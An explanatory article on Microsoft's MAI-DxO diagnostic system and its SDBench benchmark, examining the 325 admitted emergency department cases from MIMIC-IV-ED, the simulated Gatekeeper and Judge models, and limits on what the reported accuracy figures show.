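# Microsoft's MAI-DxO on 325 emergency department cases

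## Why Microsoft added emergency department cases to its diagnosis test

In October 2026, researchers at Microsoft reported that their diagnostic software, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), correctly diagnosed 80% of a set of simulated emergency department cases. Doctors tested on the same set correctly diagnosed 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

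The cases came from data on admissions to US emergency rooms, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). MAI-DxO is software that makes a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, act as a panel of doctors who discuss what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to stop. Microsoft first tested it in 2025 on medical puzzles that a leading medical journal prints for its readers. That test left open whether software that solves such puzzles can also diagnose more ordinary patients. The emergency cases, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, bear on that question.

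### Diagnosis one step at a time

Both tests measure sequential diagnosis, which means reaching a diagnosis step by step, choosing each question or medical test based on earlier answers. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's first announcement of the work, gives the example of a patient with a cough and a fever. The clinician may order blood tests and a chest X-ray and read the results before feeling confident that the patient has pneumonia. At each step, the clinician revises a list of possible diseases (the differential diagnosis) and decides whether the evidence is good enough to stop.

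Most tests of medical AI don't require the model to choose which medical tests to order. They give it a vignette, a summary of the patient's complaint, history, examination findings and test results, and ask for the diagnosis. Existing medical AI models typically work the same way, taking in all the information at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explained. But the choice of tests in a vignette is itself a clue. If a file contains a blood test for toxic alcohols, for example, a doctor had already suspected poisoning.

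Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that vignettes risk overstating what a model can do. A model can score well on them even if it tends to settle on an answer too early, order tests indiscriminately or stick to its first guess, because it has no chance to make those mistakes on a vignette. Exams had also become too easy to be informative. King and Nori pointed out that language models had reached near-perfect scores on the US medical licensing examination within three years. Outside Microsoft, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) share the complaint in *DDX-TRACE*, a benchmark built largely at the Technical University of Munich, which starts from the premise that diagnosis is a workup in which clinicians decide what evidence to get and when they have enough.

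The idea is older than language models. Nori and colleagues trace it to programs from the 1960s and later that used Bayesian probability and decision theory in kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. In outline, such a program gives each disease a starting probability, revises the probabilities after every finding, and picks the next test by weighing what it is likely to reveal against its cost. These programs could perform at an expert's level in a narrow field, but they spread slowly because experts had to supply by hand the probabilities connecting each finding with each disease. A language model doesn't need these hand-supplied probabilities, which makes the old approach practical across all of medicine.

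One case from the 2025 work shows what a sequential test can reveal. A patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's model o3, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. When MAI-DxO ran the same model as a panel, it considered a toxin picked up in the hospital in the first round and asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted swallowing it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795. A vignette that mentioned the sanitizer would have given the answer away to both, hiding this difference. Nori and colleagues chose the example themselves, however, so it doesn't show how often the panel helps.

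### The 2025 preprint

Microsoft released the first results on June 30, 2025, as a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. Nori and colleagues had turned 304 consecutive cases, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) between 2017 and 2025, into interactive exercises called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench. A doctor or an AI system began with two or three sentences about the patient, had to ask for all other information, and then gave a single diagnosis.

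MAI-DxO's best score, the 85.5% that most reports repeated, came from its most elaborate configuration, in which several simulated panels worked on each case in parallel and another panel chose among their answers. A single panel with no spending limit scored 81.9%. The underlying model, o3, scored 78.6% with a short, plain prompt and no panel. The panels therefore added between three and seven points of accuracy to a model that was already far ahead of the doctors. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 points.

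The comparison group was 21 doctors practicing in the United States or Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 19.9% accuracy, and the best reached 41%. They had no limit on time or tests, and spent just under 12 minutes per case.

The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent of the 304 cases. The developers had set those 56 aside until the design of MAI-DxO was final. The headline comparison is therefore between a software score on 304 cases and a human score on 56. Scoring everyone on the same cases would not have closed the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set.

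Holding back the newest cases also helped check for memorization. If a language model was trained on some of the journal's case reports, it could recall those diagnoses without working them out. Most of the 56 held-back cases were published after the 2025 models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases. This is fairly good evidence that its results did not come mainly from memorization.

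### Rare diseases and closed books

The 304 cases are an unusual sample of illness. They come from the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a weekly NEJM series that describes how doctors diagnosed one patient. The journal selects cases that are difficult and useful for teaching, and many took several specialists to solve. A few of the diagnoses are familiar, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, but others are conditions that most doctors will never see, such as a biologically active tumor that caused low blood sugar in a newborn.

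Critics in 2025 asked whether success on such cases would carry over to other patients. The subheading of The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* was "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?" It refers to a proverb taught to medical students, that when they hear hoofbeats they should think of horses, not zebras, meaning that they should consider common illnesses before rare ones.

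There is a statistical reason to take the objection seriously. Suppose a symptom is ten times as frequent among people with a rare disease as among people with a common one, but the common disease has a thousand times as many patients. Someone with the symptom is still a hundred times as likely to have the common disease. A case series that favors rare diseases does not reflect these odds. Leaning toward rare diagnoses would therefore raise a system's score on the journal's cases, even though it would make the system less accurate on patients in a waiting room.

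Nori and colleagues conceded the point and added that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in someone who had none. For a system that might one day advise the public, that rate matters at least as much as its score on hard cases. The researchers wrote that future work should test MAI-DxO where the mix of diseases reflects routine practice, and King and Nori also called for tests on everyday presentations. These recommendations are the closest thing to a stated reason for adding the emergency cases.

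The other main criticism was that the doctors, as The Stack pointed out, had worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues, specialists or AI. Hardly any doctor practices like that. Nori and colleagues had a practical reason for the ban, since the original case reports are online and a search might have turned up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, which would have mixed a machine's performance into the human score. King and Nori defended the rule as a fair comparison with "raw human performance." The defense is reasonable, but it means the 20% measures only what a generalist can work out from memory about a disease that he or she may never have seen.

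Using generalists made the comparison even more uneven. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who then runs the advanced tests, but in SDBench the family doctor had to finish the case alone. Nori and colleagues themselves asked whether such a system should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital's physicians, but they left the question open.

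### What the *Science* version changed

The 2026 paper kept the 304 NEJM cases and added the emergency set. This time the work went through peer review, as International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) noted. The paper included doctors who could consult textbooks and online references ("open-book") as well as doctors who could not ("closed-book"). It also replaced o3 with newer models. The main results used GPT-5, and the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

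MAI-DxO scored 83% on the NEJM cases, while open-book doctors scored 36% and closed-book doctors 22%, EconoTimes reported. The closed-book score is close to the 20% that doctors scored in 2025, which suggests that the earlier group was not unusually weak. If the open-book and closed-book doctors were otherwise alike, access to references raised scores by about 14 points. The critics were right that the ban on references had held the doctors back, but lifting it closed less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO, so the ban cannot have been the main reason MAI-DxO outscored them.

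The apparent drop in MAI-DxO's score from 85.5% to 83%, despite a better model, is probably due to a difference in configuration. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a report by the technology site TechCrunch, gave GPT-5 alone 78.9% on the NEJM cases and put the gain from MAI-DxO at about four points, which adds up to the 83%. The closest match from 2025 is then the single panel, which scored 81.9%.

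The same figures show that most of the diagnostic ability comes from the underlying model. Without the panel, GPT-5 scored more than 40 points higher than the open-book doctors. MAI-DxO raised the score of a weaker model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.4% to almost 69%, still well below GPT-5 on its own. But GPT-5.5 scored 72% alone, less than its predecessor, and almost 87% with MAI-DxO, the highest of these scores. The panel can therefore help even a strong model considerably, though how much it helps varies between models and is hard to predict.

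Newer models also make memorization harder to rule out. All 304 cases had been published by the end of 2025, months before the release of GPT-5.5, so publication dates alone can no longer show that the cases were not in its training data. The model's low score without the panel suggests that it was not recalling the answers, but this evidence is indirect.

The new version did not address one criticism. The doctors in the NEJM comparison were still primary care physicians and general internists working individually, as Сизов reported, whereas cases like these normally go to specialists or teams. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) called this "an important catch." The 36% therefore measures how one generalist with reference works does on a case that a hospital would give to several people, and does not estimate how those people would do together.

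The emergency department cases address the objection that the test relied on rare diseases. The patients had gone to a hospital because they felt ill or were hurt, and no journal editor had chosen their cases for being medically interesting. EconoTimes described the cases as "more typical," but how typical they are depends on which visits Microsoft selected from the emergency room data and what it counted as the correct diagnosis for each.

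## The 325 cases and how routine they are

Microsoft took the 325 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of emergency department visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, between 2011 and 2019. The cases make up about one in every 1,300 visits in the database.

Microsoft presented the 325 cases as common reasons for visiting a US emergency department, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. But the hospital admitted all of these patients, so the set excludes people who went home after their visit, as most emergency patients do.

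### What the hospital recorded

*MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of about 425,000 emergency department stays. Each stay begins with triage, a quick assessment of how urgently the patient needs care. Staff record the patient's temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pain and reason for the visit, and assign a severity from 1 (most severe) to 5. The database also holds later vital signs, the medicines the patient was already taking, the medicines the department's automated cabinet dispensed, and where the patient went afterward. After the visit, trained coders translate the diagnosis into up to nine International Classification of Diseases codes, which the hospital uses for billing.

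These tables alone could not support a realistic diagnostic exercise, because they contain no blood test results, no scans, and only a few words about why the patient came. The missing information is in other databases from the same hospital, which researchers can connect using shared identifiers. MIMIC-IV holds laboratory results, prescriptions and intensive care records, and MIMIC-CXR holds chest X-rays. If the hospital admitted the patient, another identifier links the emergency visit to the record of the hospital stay. The wider MIMIC collection also includes discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves the hospital.

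Before releasing the data, Johnson and colleagues replaced patients' identifiers with random ones, blanked out personal details in the free text, and moved each patient's dates to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. They shifted all of one patient's dates together, which preserves the order of that patient's events, but readers can't tell which patients came in around the same time. The records therefore lack information that a doctor on duty may have, such as that four people came in that week with the same stomach illness.

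Even in this form, the records are not public. MIMIC's maintainers warn that the data still contain detailed information about patients' care. Researchers must take a course on research with human subjects, obtain credentials from PhysioNet, the site that hosts the data, and sign a data use agreement. The same conditions apply to the cases that Microsoft made from the records. An outside team that meets these conditions can rerun the emergency test, whereas the NEJM cases require a separate license from the journal.

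The database covers one hospital before the pandemic, so no patient in it had Covid-19. The hospital is a teaching hospital that treats complicated illness, so its mix of patients differs from that of a small community hospital. Staff kept the records to treat patients, not to support research, so the quality varies. Johnson and colleagues warn of implausible values and missing entries, and add that the records do not clearly show many treatments, even major ones such as inserting a breathing tube.

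### How a record became a test case

On the benchmark's project page, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain that each case opens with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. They describe the emergency cases as "closer in form to discharge summaries," apparently in contrast to the journal's polished case reports.

The format matters because a discharge summary covers the whole hospital stay. Suppose a man comes to the emergency department with a fever and back pain. The emergency doctor takes blood, suspects an infection and admits him. On the second day an MRI shows an abscess near his spine, and on the third a laboratory identifies the bacterium. The discharge summary includes all of this. A system working from that summary could order the MRI in its first round and get the result at once. Its task would then be to match the conclusion of a three-day stay, which is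 different from the emergency doctor's task of assessing him within a few hours. Microsoft may have cut the later results from the files, but the available accounts do not report whether it did.

Hindsight also affects what a summary contains. Doctors write it when they know, or believe they know, what was wrong, so they tend to include the findings that fit and leave out the false leads. A real patient mentions irrelevant details and may forget the important one. A case built from a summary is therefore likely to be tidier than the original visit, and probably easier to diagnose. MAI-DxO and the doctors worked from the same kind of file, so this may have raised both scores and does not by itself explain the gap between them.

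The opening summary may also make the cases harder. Many emergency patients arrive with the diagnosis partly known. A woman with known heart failure is short of breath again, or another hospital has sent a man with a scan that shows appendicitis. If the summary must not reveal the diagnosis, the developers have to hide such facts or leave such patients out. Either choice leaves the set with fewer easy diagnoses than a normal shift.

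The available accounts also do not report how Microsoft chose the 325 stays. A random draw from admitted patients would roughly match the hospital's mix of illnesses, so most cases would be common illnesses. A disease responsible for one admission in 1,000 would have only about a 28% chance of appearing at all. If Microsoft instead balanced the sample across diagnoses, it would contain many more rare diseases.

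The *Science* paper describes the NEJM and emergency cases together as having "final diagnoses ranging from common conditions to rare disorders," in a passage quoted by the news site ummid.com in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). That description would be accurate even if all the rare disorders were in the NEJM cases.

Nori and colleagues also divided the cases into training, validation and test sets. Developers typically use validation scores to guide changes to a system, then use the test set to check whether the improvements hold on cases that played no part in those changes. Nori and colleagues exclude the training cases from their published results but combine the validation and test cases into one score.

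Combining the validation and test cases could hide a drop in performance between them. The available accounts do not give the real group sizes, but suppose that Microsoft used 200 of the 325 emergency cases for validation and 125 for testing. If MAI-DxO solved 168 of the first group (84%) and only 93 of the second (74%), its combined score would still be 80.3%, the figure that ummid.com quoted from the paper. A large drop is not especially likely, since in the 2025 preprint MAI-DxO did about as well on the held-back NEJM cases as on the others, and even 74% would be far above the doctors' 47%.

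### Only patients whom the hospital admitted

The passage from the *Science* paper also calls the cases "emergency department–to–admission encounters," meaning visits that ended with the patient's admission to the hospital. This is the most important detail for judging whether the cases were routine.

The 325 cases include only patients who were admitted to the hospital. In US government surveys, roughly one in eight emergency visits leads to admission. Johnson and colleagues point out that emergency patients range from people with mild abrasions to people with life-threatening heart complications. Their database has eight categories for how a visit ended, including going home, transferring elsewhere and leaving before seeing a doctor.

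Microsoft's reason was probably practical. A test built on questions and answers needs a long record, and doctors write discharge summaries for patients who have stayed in the hospital. For someone who went home after two hours, the MIMIC databases may hold vital signs, medicines, blood tests and billing codes, but little text about details such as how the pain began.

Selecting admitted patients changes which diseases are likely. Many people who come in with chest pain have a strained muscle, heartburn or a panic attack, and go home. Those who are admitted are much more likely to have a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung. A doctor who reads "chest pain" at the start of one of these cases should therefore suspect a dangerous cause more strongly than a doctor who hears the same complaint at triage.

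The emergency cases may avoid most of the NEJM cases' bias toward rare diseases, depending on how Microsoft chose the stays, but they favor serious diseases over minor ones.

EconoTimes' phrase "more typical" is fair as a comparison with the journal's cases, but "routine" is too strong if it suggests the usual mix of emergency department patients. At best, the cases represent ordinary hospital admissions from one emergency department, not the majority of emergency patients, who didn't need to be admitted. Some of the admitted patients may still have had nothing seriously wrong, because hospitals admit some people for observation and find no disease.

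### False alarms and missed emergencies

A false alarm here is a serious diagnosis given to someone who has no serious disease. A test can measure how often false alarms happen only if it includes people without serious disease.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 emergency visits, 125 patients are admitted and 875 go home. For simplicity, all the admitted patients are seriously ill and none of the others are. Two diagnostic systems, A and B, each name the right disease for 100 of the admitted patients and the wrong serious disease for the other 25. They differ only in their diagnoses of the patients who go home. System A diagnoses 35 of them with a serious disease, and System B diagnoses 280.

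| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses among the 125 admitted patients | 100 (80%) | 100 (80%) |
| False alarms among the 875 patients who go home | 35 (4%) | 280 (32%) |
| Patients who really are seriously ill, among all those given a serious diagnosis | 125 of 160 (78%) | 125 of 405 (31%) |

Both systems score 80% when tested on the admitted patients. Yet more than two-thirds of the people System B diagnoses with a serious disease do not have one, and many of them would have unnecessary scans, blood tests or overnight hospital stays. Testing on more admitted patients, even thousands more, would not reveal this difference between the systems.

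MAI-DxO's 80% fits either pattern. Nothing in the published results suggests that it behaves like System B, but the emergency cases are not enough to rule that out. Adding them has therefore done little to close the gap that the researchers conceded in 2025.

The absence of patients who went home may also affect the comparison with doctors. Anyone who is quick to suspect a serious disease has an advantage when nearly every patient has one. Generalists spend much of their time at work seeing people whose complaints turn out to be minor. If this made them slower to suspect serious disease in the test, it lowered their scores, although the same caution would have served them well with the missing patients.

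The test also cannot measure the opposite error, sending home a patient who needs a hospital bed, because doctors had recognized that all 325 patients needed one. Sending home someone who is having a heart attack or developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is one of the most dangerous mistakes in an emergency department. Catching these patients would be one of the best reasons to use a system like MAI-DxO.

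Researchers could look for those patients in MIMIC-IV-ED. It identifies each person by the same code across visits, so a search could find people who went home, came back within days and were then admitted. Their first visits would be a demanding test of whether software could have spotted the danger, but the records of those visits are thin, which would make the cases hard to build.

### Whether the recorded diagnosis is right

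SDBench marks an answer by comparing it with a reference diagnosis, which is treated as correct. In the hospital's records, that diagnosis could have come from the billing codes for the emergency visit, the separate codes for the hospital stay that follows, or the discharge summary, which names the diagnoses in words. The available accounts do not report which of these Microsoft used, or whether doctors reviewed the choice.

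The candidates for the reference diagnosis can differ. Suppose an elderly woman arrives confused and feverish. The coders might record her emergency visit as "altered mental status," which is a symptom, not a cause. After four days in the hospital, her codes might include sepsis, a urinary tract infection, kidney injury and dementia. Her discharge summary might list the urinary infection as the cause of the whole episode. All of these are defensible, but SDBench requires a single diagnosis. If the reference is the urinary infection, a doctor who answers "sepsis" could be marked wrong despite having found the most urgent problem.

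Billing codes would be a particularly weak basis for the reference. Their order offers some guidance, though Johnson and colleagues note that the first code is usually, but not always, the most relevant. The discharge summary is probably a better source, because the doctors who treated the patient wrote it after seeing the results.

Those doctors can still be wrong. The NEJM diagnoses are less likely to be wrong, because the journal prefers cases with a definite answer, often confirmed by a tissue sample or a specific test. An ordinary hospital stay often ends with less certainty. A patient with a cough and a shadow on an X-ray improves on antibiotics, the doctors record a diagnosis of pneumonia, and nobody investigates further.

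If one in ten reference diagnoses were wrong, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 90%. Wrong reference diagnoses can also raise a score. The doctors who made the mistake also wrote the summary, and they probably included the evidence that misled them. A system that works from the same evidence may reach the same wrong conclusion and get credit for it. The 80% therefore measures how often MAI-DxO agreed with the hospital's recorded diagnosis. In most cases that is probably the same as being right. Independent specialists could review a sample of the files to estimate how often it isn't.

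### Whether the models had seen the cases

A model is less likely to have memorized the emergency cases than the NEJM case reports. Access to MIMIC's records is restricted, so they are much less likely to be in training data, much of which comes from the public web.

Despite the restrictions, a model could still have been trained on some of these records. A researcher could break the agreement, for example by posting records online, and scientific papers based on the data may describe individual patients. But a model would probably recall one of these records less easily than a famous case, because models best memorize text that appears many times in their training data, and a discharge summary is one document among many similar ones.

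MAI-DxO scored only about three points lower on the emergency cases than on the NEJM cases, while doctors scored almost 11 points higher on the emergency cases, according to the paper's figures in ummid.com's report. This is rough evidence that MAI-DxO was not mostly recalling published cases, because its score should then have fallen much further on the restricted emergency cases. It is still a little odd that MAI-DxO did slightly worse on cases that doctors apparently found easier. Some memorization of the NEJM cases could explain this. So could wrong or ambiguous reference diagnoses in the emergency set, which would lower a high score more than a low one.

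The restrictions also remove one reason for the 2025 ban on search engines. An ordinary web search should not turn up an anonymous Boston patient's record, so doctors can look things up during an emergency case with little risk of finding the case itself.

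## How a simulated emergency visit runs and is marked

In a simulated SDBench visit, the doctor or AI system being tested exchanges typed messages with the Gatekeeper, a language model that holds the patient's file. A second language model, the Judge, marks the final diagnosis. Nori and colleagues briefly describe this procedure for both the NEJM and emergency cases on the benchmark's project page. Most of the known detail comes from the 2025 preprint, which had only NEJM cases, so Microsoft may have changed parts of the procedure for the emergency set.

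### Asking, testing and committing

The opening summary gives the participant little information. In one case from the preprint by Nori and colleagues, the participant was initially told only that a 52-year-old man in Argentina had a fever and failing lungs, that scans showed cloudy patches in his lungs, and that red cells made up an unusually large share of his blood.

The participant can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or give a diagnosis. Questions and tests can continue for many rounds, but the participant can give only one diagnosis, which ends the visit.

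Participants must order specific tests, such as a "complete blood count", to get results; a request for "blood work" is refused. Without this rule, a participant could ask for every result at once, and the exercise would turn back into a vignette.

In the preprint, the Gatekeeper ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model. It had the whole case file, including the final diagnosis, and followed rules that doctors had helped to write. It described a scan only when a participant ordered that scan. If a finding was enough to prove a disease, the Gatekeeper revealed it only when a participant ordered the exact test that would show it. It did not interpret results, so it could report a low sodium level but not what might have caused it.

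MAI-DxO could include up to five questions or three tests in one turn, while the doctors made one request at a time. This difference does not seem to have affected accuracy. When Nori and colleagues limited MAI-DxO to one request at a time on the 56 newest NEJM cases, it solved 83.9% of them, the same share as with several requests per turn.

### Why the Gatekeeper invents results

A case file contains only what the patient's doctors asked and tested, but participants often ask for other information. In early trials, the Gatekeeper answered such requests with "Not Available." Nori and colleagues found that this reply gave participants a clue. If a spinal tap result is not available, for example, the patient's doctors probably never suspected meningitis, and the participant can stop considering it. The reply also discouraged reasonable lines of investigation that the original doctors had not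 followed.

The researchers therefore had the Gatekeeper make up a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without telling the participant that it is made up. According to the project page, the 2026 version does the same.

The preprint includes one full transcript, in which each answer has a label, hidden from participants, showing whether it came from the file. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and large blood vessels. MAI-DxO asked 15 questions and ordered six tests. Nine of the 21 answers came from the file, and the Gatekeeper invented the other 12.

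Some of the invented answers influenced the diagnosis. MAI-DxO at first favored IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that scars organs, and ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4. After the Gatekeeper invented a normal level, MAI-DxO moved that disease down to third place on its list and put Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood cancer, at the top. It then ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the legs, and the Gatekeeper invented results showing the cells and bone hardening typical of Erdheim-Chester disease. A genetic test that was actually in the file also pointed to Erdheim-Chester disease, the correct diagnosis.

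One invented detail could also lead to another. The Gatekeeper made up a list of the woman's medicines that included desmopressin, a hormone drug. When MAI-DxO asked why she took it, the Gatekeeper answered that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder and a known complication of Erdheim-Chester disease.

The Gatekeeper invents results to match what a test would probably have shown, and it has access to the final diagnosis, so these results tend to support that diagnosis.

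Nori and colleagues asked a panel of physicians to check 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, both real and invented, for hints about the diagnosis, findings that nobody had ordered, and interpretations. The panel flagged eight answers as possibly problematic, but after discussion decided that none had given the diagnosis away. This is good evidence that the Gatekeeper followed its rules, but it can't show that the invented results were accurate, because nobody had done those tests on the real patients.

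### Invented results in emergency records

The Gatekeeper may invent answers more often in the emergency cases, because doctors treating an ordinary emergency patient order fewer tests and write less down. Even with an NEJM case report, which is several pages long and describes an unusually thorough investigation, it had to invent more than half of the answers in the printed transcript. The available accounts do not give the share of invented answers in the emergency set or state whether physicians reviewed the Gatekeeper's answers there.

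The most serious risk is that an invented result will support a diagnosis that the hospital never confirmed. For example, a hospital might have recorded pneumonia after only an X-ray, and a participant then orders a CT scan that the patient never had. The Gatekeeper has "pneumonia" in its file, so it describes a scan that shows pneumonia. If the patient had a lung tumor instead, a real scan might have revealed it, but the invented one would lead even a careful participant to repeat the hospital's mistake.

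Invented results may also be more reliable than real ones. Rapid flu tests miss a substantial share of people who have the flu. If the Gatekeeper reports a positive result for every patient whose recorded diagnosis is flu, the simulated test never misses a case. Emergency doctors have to decide how much to trust a negative result, a problem that participants in the simulation would face less often.

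The Gatekeeper may also return a made-up normal result for a test that would have been abnormal, especially if the file contains little about the illness. This could lead a participant away from the right answer.

Doctors and MAI-DxO both receive invented results, so inventing them doesn't automatically favor either. But if the invented results mostly support the recorded diagnosis, they give more help to whoever orders more tests that aren't in the case file. An outside team with access to the records could check how much this matters by counting the invented results in each case and comparing accuracy between cases with few and cases with many.

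### One model in five roles

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and software that works with existing models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, IT之家 reported. Microsoft did not train a new model for it.

The instructions tell one model to play five doctors. As "Dr. Hypothesis," it keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with a probability for each, and revises the list after every new finding. As "Dr. Test-Chooser," it picks up to three tests per round, preferring those whose results would best distinguish between the leading diseases.

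"Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis by pointing out evidence that does not fit and proposing tests that could disprove it. "Dr. Stewardship" suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and can veto expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much. "Dr. Checklist" works in the background to make sure the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

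After this discussion, the panel agrees on whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. It gives a diagnosis only if its certainty is above a threshold, whose value the preprint does not give. If the panel asks questions or orders tests, it holds another round of discussion once it has the answers or results.

In the printed transcript, the discussion before each test order is only a few lines long. The model lists its three leading diseases and the most decisive test, then adds a sentence or two for each of several roles. When it gives a diagnosis, the software prompts it to check that it is "quite sure" and offers more tests. The model can continue investigating or repeat its answer. The preprint describes no such prompt for the doctors, who may also have benefited from one.

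The Chinese outlet 字母榜 retold an example from the *Science* paper that shows what the panel can add, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests, and gave a combination of causes that missed the real one. With MAI-DxO, the same model linked the bleeding gums and lost teeth to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit. It raised scurvy as a possible diagnosis, and a vitamin C test confirmed it.

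The example fits what Nori and colleagues saw in 2025 when they read cases on which MAI-DxO and o3 alone had disagreed. MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against its first idea and revised it, while o3 alone tended to keep its first impression. But the preprint does not report scores with individual roles switched off, so it's not clear which of the five roles produce the improvement. The gain might come mostly from Dr. Challenger, or simply from having the model write down and rank its hypotheses.

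Doctors on a real panel can also correct one another because they know different things, as a cardiologist and an infectious disease specialist do. MAI-DxO's five simulated doctors all draw on the same model, so if it lacks information about a disease, all five miss it. Their panel can help the model use its medical information more carefully, but can't add to that information.

### A fictional case, from complaint to diagnosis

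The following case is fictional. It follows the rules in the preprint and does not come from the 325 emergency cases.

In the opening summary, a 58-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath and low blood oxygen. MAI-DxO asks when the problem began, whether she has pain or has traveled recently, what medicines she takes, and what illnesses she has had.

The Gatekeeper finds four of the answers in the file. The patient's breathlessness began the previous evening, and her chest hurts when she breathes in. She returned from a 14-hour flight three days earlier, and she takes estrogen tablets for menopause symptoms. The file has no information about past illnesses, so the Gatekeeper invents the answer that she has had no heart or lung disease.

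The model, as Dr. Hypothesis, gives pulmonary embolism a 60% probability, pneumonia 25% and a heart attack 10%. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that has traveled to the lungs, usually from a leg, and long flights and estrogen tablets both raise the risk.

Dr. Stewardship proposes starting with a D-dimer test, a cheap blood test that is usually positive when the body is breaking down a clot. Suppose the test is positive in 95% of people with an embolism and in 55% of people without one. Of 100 patients like this woman, 60 have an embolism, and 3 of them test negative. Of the 40 without one, 18 test negative. After a negative test, the chance of an embolism would still be 3 in 21, or about 14%. That is too high to rule out a disease that can kill, so she would need a scan whatever the blood test showed. The panel skips the blood test and orders a CT scan of the arteries in her lungs.

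Dr. Challenger points out that a heart attack can also cause sudden breathlessness. The panel adds an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

The Gatekeeper reports from the file that the CT scan shows clots in both lungs and an enlarged right side of the heart, and that the ECG shows a fast, regular rhythm. The file has no troponin result, so the Gatekeeper invents a slightly raised level, which fits a heart straining to pump blood past the clots. The panel is now certain enough to give its diagnosis, "Acute pulmonary embolism in both lungs, with strain on the right side of the heart," and repeats it when the software asks it to confirm.

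### How the Judge marks the answer

The Judge compares the answer with the reference diagnosis, which Microsoft took from the hospital's records. In the preprint, the Judge was OpenAI's o3 model, which had access to the full case file and followed instructions that physicians had written. It checked whether the answer named the right disease, cause and part of the body, and whether it was specific and complete enough. Differences in wording did not matter if the medical meaning was the same.

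The scale runs from 1 to 5. If the reference diagnosis in the fictional case is "acute pulmonary embolism with right heart strain," the Judge would probably mark possible answers like this:

| Final answer | Likely mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acute pulmonary embolism in both lungs, with strain on the right side of the heart | 5 | Matches the reference and adds a correct, related detail |
| Pulmonary embolism | 4 | Names the right disease but omits the heart strain, with little effect on treatment overall |
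| Blood clot in a vein | 3 | Names the right kind of disease but omits that a clot has reached the lungs |
| Right-sided heart failure | 2 | Names an effect of the clot without its cause |
| Panic attack | 1 | Is completely wrong, and acting on it could kill the patient |

Answers marked 4 or 5 count as correct. Nori and colleagues set the threshold there because an answer marked 4 would leave the patient's care largely unchanged, while an answer marked 3 would change the tests the patient needs or the expected course of the illness.

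This is a sensible standard, since a diagnosis is useful mainly for guiding care. But the line between a 3 and a 4 is not always clear. Doctors treat clots in the legs and in the lungs with many of the same drugs, so a lenient marker might give "blood clot in a vein" a 4. The headline percentages depend on how the Judge scores borderline answers.

Borderline answers may be more common among emergency patients, who often have several problems at once. The scale gives a 3 to an answer that combines the correct diagnosis with an unrelated one. If an elderly man has both pneumonia and worsening heart failure, but the reference diagnosis names only the pneumonia, a doctor who correctly names both could lose credit. The Judge can see the whole file and may allow for this, but the published scale has no rule for patients with more than one serious problem.

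The scale also does not specify which stage of treatment matters. An answer of "sepsis" without the source of the infection may be enough to guide the first hour of treatment but not the next week, so the Judge could reasonably mark it either way.

### How often the Judge agreed with doctors

To check the Judge, Microsoft's own physicians independently marked 112 diagnoses from the NEJM cases, half from MAI-DxO's most accurate configuration and half from the doctors in the comparison. They agreed with the Judge on whether the diagnosis was correct in all but five cases (almost 96%). In four of those five, the physicians thought the Judge had been too strict.

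Nori and colleagues reported this agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 for the doctors' answers.

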